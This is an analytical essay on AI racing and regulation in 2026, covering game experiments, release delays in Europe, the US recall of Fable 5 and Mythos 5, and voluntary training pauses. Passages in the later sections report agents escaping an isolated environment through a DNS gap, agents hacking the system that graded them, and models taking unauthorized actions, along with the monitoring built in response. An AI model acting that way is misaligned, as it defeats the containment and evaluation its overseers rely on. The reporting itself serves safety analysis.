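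The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those with 60 percent. After the first round, both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent in a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later. Players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

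The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied each other. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had odds of choosing Unsafe about 2.4 times as high as one whose rival had chosen Safe.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round behavior. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect had the opposite sign. It would be premature to advise regulators to focus on the company in second place.

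The copying is more relevant to the dispute between the models. It suggests that people respond to what a rival has just done, which Fudenberg and Koh assume and Gan's model does not allow. Such responses could help spread restraint as well as recklessness. But the researchers caution that they cannot show that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

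The game differs from a contest between developers in ways that limit what it can show. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, shared danger is the main reason to slow down. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Participants also played as individuals, for a few pounds over about twenty minutes, with no board, regulator, staff or reputation to consider.

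Such experiments test a mechanism better than they predict what a company will do. If people often fail to sustain joint restraint in a simple game with full information, even when they gain from it, that is a reason for caution about relying on it in a harder game. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, commitments or a coordinated slowdown to the game. A version in which a disaster harms every player and players see each other's moves only after a few rounds would test Fudenberg and Koh's argument more directly.

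### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models from Google. People showed all eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified, while most of the models kept to a few.

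Pham and colleagues also reconstructed an evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common. At its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe play 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. In this model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, a large enough danger makes restraint the best policy, but the people in the experiment hardly responded to the difference between a maximum risk of 60 percent and one of 90 percent.

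The seven language models may not have understood the game well. The researchers tested comprehension only on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules had not changed. The seven models may have understood the game better than Qwen did, but their choices alone can't show that.

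Some runs had three to five players, which bears on the claim that more competitors mean more danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither rate rose steadily. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence for or against Armstrong and colleagues or Gan.

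The instructions had a far larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models how cautious or daring the company's executive was, using six levels. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. When language models are used to simulate a race between companies, the outcome is therefore likely to depend heavily on how those companies are described.

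## Whether government action has changed what is released

Release records can show, at least in part, whether a government has ever changed a real developer's plans, which formal models and experiments can't. Companies have held models back from Europe for legal reasons, and in June 2026 one American official's letter took two frontier models offline worldwide. If competition always won, companies would ship every model everywhere as soon as it was ready, and no official could take one off the market.

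### Late and missing releases in Europe

The fullest count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Its researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

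GovAI found that 11 percent of releases came late or not at all to the EU, and 7 percent to the UK. The total is 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was affected in both places. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 of them. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. If regulation caused about the same share of cases in both places, it delayed or prevented roughly one in eleven releases in the EU.

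The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially where companies had trained a model on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text models. Meta had the highest rate of late or missing releases, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

The gap between the EU and the UK is informative because their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. If so, nearly the same legal text can restrict developers a lot or a little, depending on who enforces it.

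GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed or blocked any release, but the study was a weak test of the Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their legal teams and had more reason to sell widely, and that regulators had cleared up some uncertainty.

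### What the release dates can't show

A company that withholds a model from Europe has still trained it and still sells it elsewhere. The study therefore measures where and when companies release models, and provides almost no evidence about how fast they develop them. Users in the UK never had to wait for the very best model, and users in the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European software developers could build on that model from the same day as American ones.

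Public explanations for a delay are also unreliable, because a company may blame a regulator for a decision that also had commercial causes. Conversely, the study would miss a rule's effect on the product if a company changed its training data to satisfy the regulator but still released on time.

Apple's new version of Siri shows how hard it can be to tell whether regulation is the reason a company withholds a product. In October 2026, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* listed it among several AI products that had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU, along with Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots. Apple blames its absence on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open their systems to rival services, and argues that the law would give other companies' AI systems nearly unlimited access to people's phones. iDNES.cz's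 *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* reports that Reuters was told instead that the decision was Apple's alone.

Both accounts can be true. The law required Apple to open its phones to rivals if it put the new Siri on them, and Apple chose to leave it off. A rule can change what a company releases in this way without forbidding anything. Apple offers the new Siri to Mac owners in the EU, so rules about AI itself are probably not the obstacle.

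The AI Act has also had little visible effect on developers who share models openly. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the public pages of Hugging Face for references to the Act, covering repositories created up to a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Among more than four million description pages, a million discussions and over 70 million notes on changes, they found about 1,500 explicit mentions. The description pages that mentioned the Act mostly stated who was responsible for complying and rarely explained how. These results show no sign of a rush to comply, but developers can follow a law without naming it, and the leading paid models aren't distributed this way, so the finding is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

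These European delays show that rules can constrain what companies release. John Lidiard, who worked on the GovAI study, treats lost access as a drawback that lawmakers should weigh when they write AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). But none of the delays came from a rule against catastrophic risk, so evidence on whether a government will stop a model because it seems dangerous has to come from the United States.

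### How the United States recalled Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it, to defend computer systems. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private testers helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

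Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The Miami Herald reported that the department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not.

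The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The department cited two legal grounds. One was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on products that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

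It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

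Harvard Law Review expects the department to cite distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. The department would argue that enough access to a model's answers amounts to receiving part of the technology. The essay considers this a stretch because, under the department's rules, the mere possibility of extracting a technology has not counted as releasing it. The customer that challenged the order made its case on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

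### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality to comply. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig adds that foreign employees can reach a model through their company's own software, without logging in to Anthropic's service.

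The resulting shutdown did not affect older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The order did not formally apply to American users, but it had the same effect on them as a ban.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

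### What Anthropic gave in return

In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted Anthropic's promises on security and future releases, but reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the promises have not been made public.

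Anthropic did publish its own, longer list of commitments. It promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and provide computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, since Anthropic had been letting government partners test models before release for nearly two years.

The clearest change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to screen requests. In more than 99 percent of cases it blocks the method Amazon found, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which annoys paying customers.

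Anthropic would probably not have accepted that drawback so quickly without the order. The company maintained throughout that the flaw was minor, and its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The recall seems to have changed a safeguard as well as a release, but if Anthropic is right about the flaw, the change did little to reduce danger. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter saying the threat was overstated.

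### The case against the process

On the day of the order, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Every known safeguard has some narrow weakness, so a rule that one such weakness justifies a recall would take every model off the market. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block a dangerous model, but it wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

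In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that it had not needed such a review (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI, the department's testing body, is responsible for such evaluations. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, it is hard to see what evaluation justified the order, though it may have formed that view only afterwards.

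Criticism in Congress went beyond this case. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to all. Just Security argued in June that the department could end speculation about its motives by publishing what the threat was and what a company had to do about it.

Some people suspected that the real target was Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had itself supplied the legal basis for the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was as part of its branding.

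### What happened to GPT-5.6

Within two weeks the government restricted OpenAI too, which makes a campaign against Anthropic a less convincing explanation for the recall. But Anthropic received an order after its launch, with a threat of criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request before its launch.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called it the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because the model had abilities like those of Mythos. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had been showing it to officials for a month. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected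 the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, so most customers waited 13 days longer than the first 20 customers. The government may not have caused all of that wait, since Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to have people spend another two weeks searching for weaknesses before the full launch.

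The White House denied that it had approved anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official's statement that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies. The statement matches the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but it is less convincing as a description of OpenAI's choice, because the company had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. Spencer Fane concludes that the voluntary framework is coercive in practice.

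However, Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic. So the recall doesn't explain why OpenAI began cooperating, though it probably helps explain why OpenAI accepted terms it disliked.

### A review framework that the public can't read

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's review was the testing before Fable 5's return. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that both companies got "nods from the government" before a wide release. OpenAI's Altman called the process very productive. Others thought much of the scramble was avoidable. One source told Axios that the government might not have needed export controls if it and the industry had already agreed on how to judge the severity of a flaw in a model's safeguards.

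Anthropic is now drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a flaw by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. A flaw that gives users nothing beyond what weaker models already offer would score low on the first criterion, which would give a regulator less reason to recall the model.

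The government's framework for reviews was due on 1 August. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations complained that the framework was confidential and urged the president to publish it. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for national security, which seems right, since publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers.

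Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the reviews work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released an upgrade, Fable 5.1, to the general public on 1 September and kept the less restricted Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. Anthropic had divided the June models the same way before any order arrived. Without knowing what the framework requires, outsiders can't tell whether it changed anything about the September release.

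### When the government wants fewer limits

Officials wanted a developer to be more careful in the recall and the GPT-5.6 review, but the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to place fewer restrictions on Claude. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in court that it agreed to drop all but two restrictions, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

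The Pentagon did not accept the two exceptions. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. Defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department while the label applies. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

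The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, finding that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority agreed that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and rejected the claim that the department was retaliating against the company for its views on AI safety.

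Much of the Washington case depends on the meaning of "manipulate" in a law about the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, from Anthropic's petition, that the majority took the word to mean arrange, operate or control. On that reading the supplier's motive doesn't matter, so the law can cover a company that limits how its product works for safety as well as a hostile foreign supplier. Anthropic argues that this reading would presumptively cover every government contractor.

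On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

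A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials in a democracy should decide how the armed forces fight, and a supplier that can veto lawful uses takes part of that decision away from them. Amodei accepts that operational decisions belong to the military. He describes the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use, and argues that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Whoever is right, the designation punished a developer for keeping a limit it regarded as a safeguard.

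### Government power is not the same as safety oversight

The cases differ in what the government wanted and in whether a developer could have known beforehand what was expected of it:

| Government action | Effect on developers | Aim | Standard known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | Some releases late or missing in Europe | Privacy | Yes, but regulators were slow to explain it |
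| Recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days offline; a stricter classifier | Keeping hacking abilities from foreign users | No |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | A limited release for 13 days | Time to test hacking abilities | No |
| Pentagon designation | Lost defence business; two limits on use kept | Military use without the company's limits | A statute existed, but courts are still deciding how far it reaches |

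Safety oversight of frontier AI has to make developers more careful about the dangers of their models. The two June interventions did that to some degree. Data protection law mostly serves another purpose, and the Pentagon's designation works against such care. Counting all four as victories for regulation over competition overstates how much protection the public has gained.

The designation adds to competitive pressure. The government is acting as a customer as well as an authority, and it favors the supplier that sets the fewest limits. A developer that refuses certain uses loses contracts, and a rival that permits those uses can win them.

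Unpredictable government power can also weaken safety, even when officials mean to strengthen it. The recall resulted from a report by researchers who had looked for a flaw and found one, and Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos had made it easier to treat the models as a threat. Companies may therefore become slower to publish what their models can do or to report weaknesses they find in rivals' models. Anthropic responded by promising to share more, but it was trying to get its models back at the time. A published standard for which flaws justify a recall would make it less risky for other companies to be equally open.

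## Whether companies slow down when no law makes them

The longest interruptions to frontier training in 2026 happened without a government order. The forced recall in June took two finished models offline, but between July and November OpenAI halted training twice and Anthropic postponed a training run, each on terms it set for itself. Developers can evidently wait a few weeks without a law requiring it. It is less clear how much they gave up by waiting, and whether they would wait again if they had more to lose.

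### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the Hugging Face breach in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. On 7 August, OpenAI found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy.

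Much of the research continued. OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining, and it kept doing smaller training runs, partly to learn how its models behaved before attempting bigger ones. But some restrictions lasted longer than two weeks. On 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra projects were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, so that work could resume before capabilities research.

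OpenAI's new monitoring system also makes further stops more likely. When it detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI will pay for the extra computing this monitoring takes rather than bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

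OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing news site 千龙网, describes the incident behind it. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to look up information inside an isolated environment reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models, but kept ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers running. It also abandoned the affected training run, even though it already penalised such escapes, and planned to start a new one.

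When training resumed, the models no longer had internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had used its own AI agents to attack the few connections it had left open for purposes such as logging, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. Three weeks after the restart, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system (Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). This suggests that OpenAI resumed training before outsiders had stopped finding problems.

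The two halts in reinforcement learning lasted about 20 days in total. OpenAI expects to pause again as the technology develops, according to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of development, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. It did so to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. In his November essay, Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, not to any incident (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

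Some news stories merged the six-week delay, which applies only to pretraining, with two other measures Anthropic took. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse, and restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. The restriction on employees may matter more to rivals than the pause in releases, because it could slow Anthropic's own research.

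Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. But starting six weeks late may not mean finishing six weeks late, because Anthropic can spend the time preparing data and improving its methods. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

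*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the January start. But it also gives the best reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had postponed pretraining of a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. This is evidence of a delay, but not of its exact length or purpose. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic who could confirm when pretraining starts, if their terms let them publish it.

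Anthropic has also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Safety research is exempt. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations of models a year, so it would limit the pace only if new models arrived every few weeks. For now, it mostly gives staff time to study a model before using it to help develop the next one.

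Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that Amodei does not say who will check the company's compliance. Safety work is hard to separate from other research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful for research.

### Models for selected users

Developers have also limited who may use a finished model. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August. In early September it said it would soon release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

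Restricting a model's release usually reduces a company's sales more than it slows its research. In August, for example, Anthropic had no plans to release its "Model 2", yet staff were using it heavily for programming, autonomous tasks and generating data (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell, so it isn't necessarily an example of caution. An Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

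Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. If they prevailed, the public would see fewer releases while the companies continued to improve their models and use them for research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

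### Staff and computing power moved to safety

In August, Anthropic temporarily halted some hacking tests and high-risk training environments after its models took unauthorized actions. It then resumed most of the training with better monitoring and isolation (Report, *Axios*, 2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability (千龙网). By the end of November, it had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and model-running teams, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

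These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the 14-day wait does, because they take experienced people away from making models more capable. They also benefit the company commercially. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Those clusters make it harder for a criminal or a foreign government to misuse stolen weights, and they also keep Anthropic's methods from its competitors.

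OpenAI has published less about moving staff than about computing power. Besides the monitoring, it used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents search its training environments for weaknesses, Business Standard reports. It could have used the same chips for research or for serving customers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Before these pauses, the companies had been weakening some of their written commitments. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would publicly acknowledge any such change. Anthropic rewrote its own pledge in early 2026, and Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* summarizes the change as a decision to race rivals rather than delay risky AI. By June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic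 was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same.

Such conditions are reasonable up to a point, since a developer that stops alone may leave the lead to someone less careful. But if each company's promise depends on what the others do, a single reckless developer can free all the others from theirs, and the promises are weakest when the race is close. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

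OpenAI keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it wrote to meet legal duties. It explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the voluntary policy also covers practices that current law does not require. The company can therefore change many of those practices without breaking any law.

Some recent commitments are stronger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would do so with a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation, though OpenAI calls this a goal not yet achieved. Anthropic's pretraining delay also did not depend on its rivals, although Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed.

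Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time, and the promise means little without a test that could trigger it.

### What rivals did during the slowdowns

Formal models predict that a company that slows down alone will lose ground, and one episode early in the year fits that prediction closely. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude because Anthropic insisted on limits. But Anthropic also gained consumers, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands.

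Rivals did not match OpenAI's training pauses. In mid-August Anthropic announced that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The release came three days before OpenAI announced its second pause, so it was not a response to that pause.

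Google also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). The releases are good evidence that Google didn't slow its products down to match its rivals. They are only weak evidence that it sped up to exploit Anthropic's pretraining delay, because the series began before Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay, and Google had probably been preparing the later models for months too.

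Anthropic kept competing with Google during the delay, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its customers could choose between new models from both companies, so any commercial cost of the delay will appear only when Anthropic's next generation arrives late.

So far there is little sign that a delay of a few weeks drives customers away. OpenAI told investors that its growth sped up after Astra's launch, even though it had slowed the release and restricted the model's most dangerous abilities. Investors' reactions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The shares had fallen below their offer price a week earlier, on the day of Mills's report, but AI shares were falling more widely at the time.

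The months-long restriction on Mythos is the best evidence that longer restraint harms the company that practices it, but this evidence depends on an estimate by an executive who wants credit for the restriction. No leading developer has tested the effect of stopping training for half a year while its rivals continued.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's call for a slowdown with a statement on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. In it, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to commit to the same. Tech Trenches points out that the statement set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

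### Why the companies paused

The reasons for past pauses help predict the next one. A company that paused because it feared accidents should pause again as its models become more dangerous, but one that paused to look responsible during a share sale may lose interest after the sale.

If companies paused mainly because they feared accidents, pauses would follow incidents and cover the activities that caused them. OpenAI's two pauses did both. No incident at Anthropic prompted its delay, but in his September essay Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. He also worried that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the breach had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about safe scaling.

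The companies may instead have paused to fix technical problems. An engineer who finds a hole in an isolated environment has to close it before continuing, whatever the company thinks about catastrophe. The fault can also spoil the training. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack the system that was grading them, and a model that cheats its grader is not learning the intended task. A company that paused for technical reasons would restart each kind of work as soon as its problems were fixed, which is largely what OpenAI did. This explains less well why OpenAI also held back its largest run to gather more evidence of alignment. Anthropic's restricted clusters took time to build, which may account for part of its delay.

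Fear of liability should make companies protect outsiders quickly and avoid precise promises. OpenAI did inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents. According to the design firm ZURB, a lawyer told TechCrunch that an overly specific safety promise can lead to a deceptive-marketing claim if the company breaks it. That risk would help explain why Anthropic promised to wait until it was "satisfied" without giving a measurable standard. But a company mainly worried about lawsuits would also have published less about its own failures. California sued OpenAI only in November, after both pauses, although OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated such a case.

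The threat of new rules is a weaker explanation for the early pauses. Congress was doing little about AI safety when OpenAI paused in August, and in the week OpenAI announced the second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not put on the brakes. The threat better explains OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company announced on 28 September, a day before industry leaders were due to meet Trump (Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*). By late November, Democrats had won Congress and a new law had become more likely. A company trying to prevent one would probably offer its own measures as a substitute, but Amodei asked for a legal wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. He may still hope to shape a law he expects to pass anyway.

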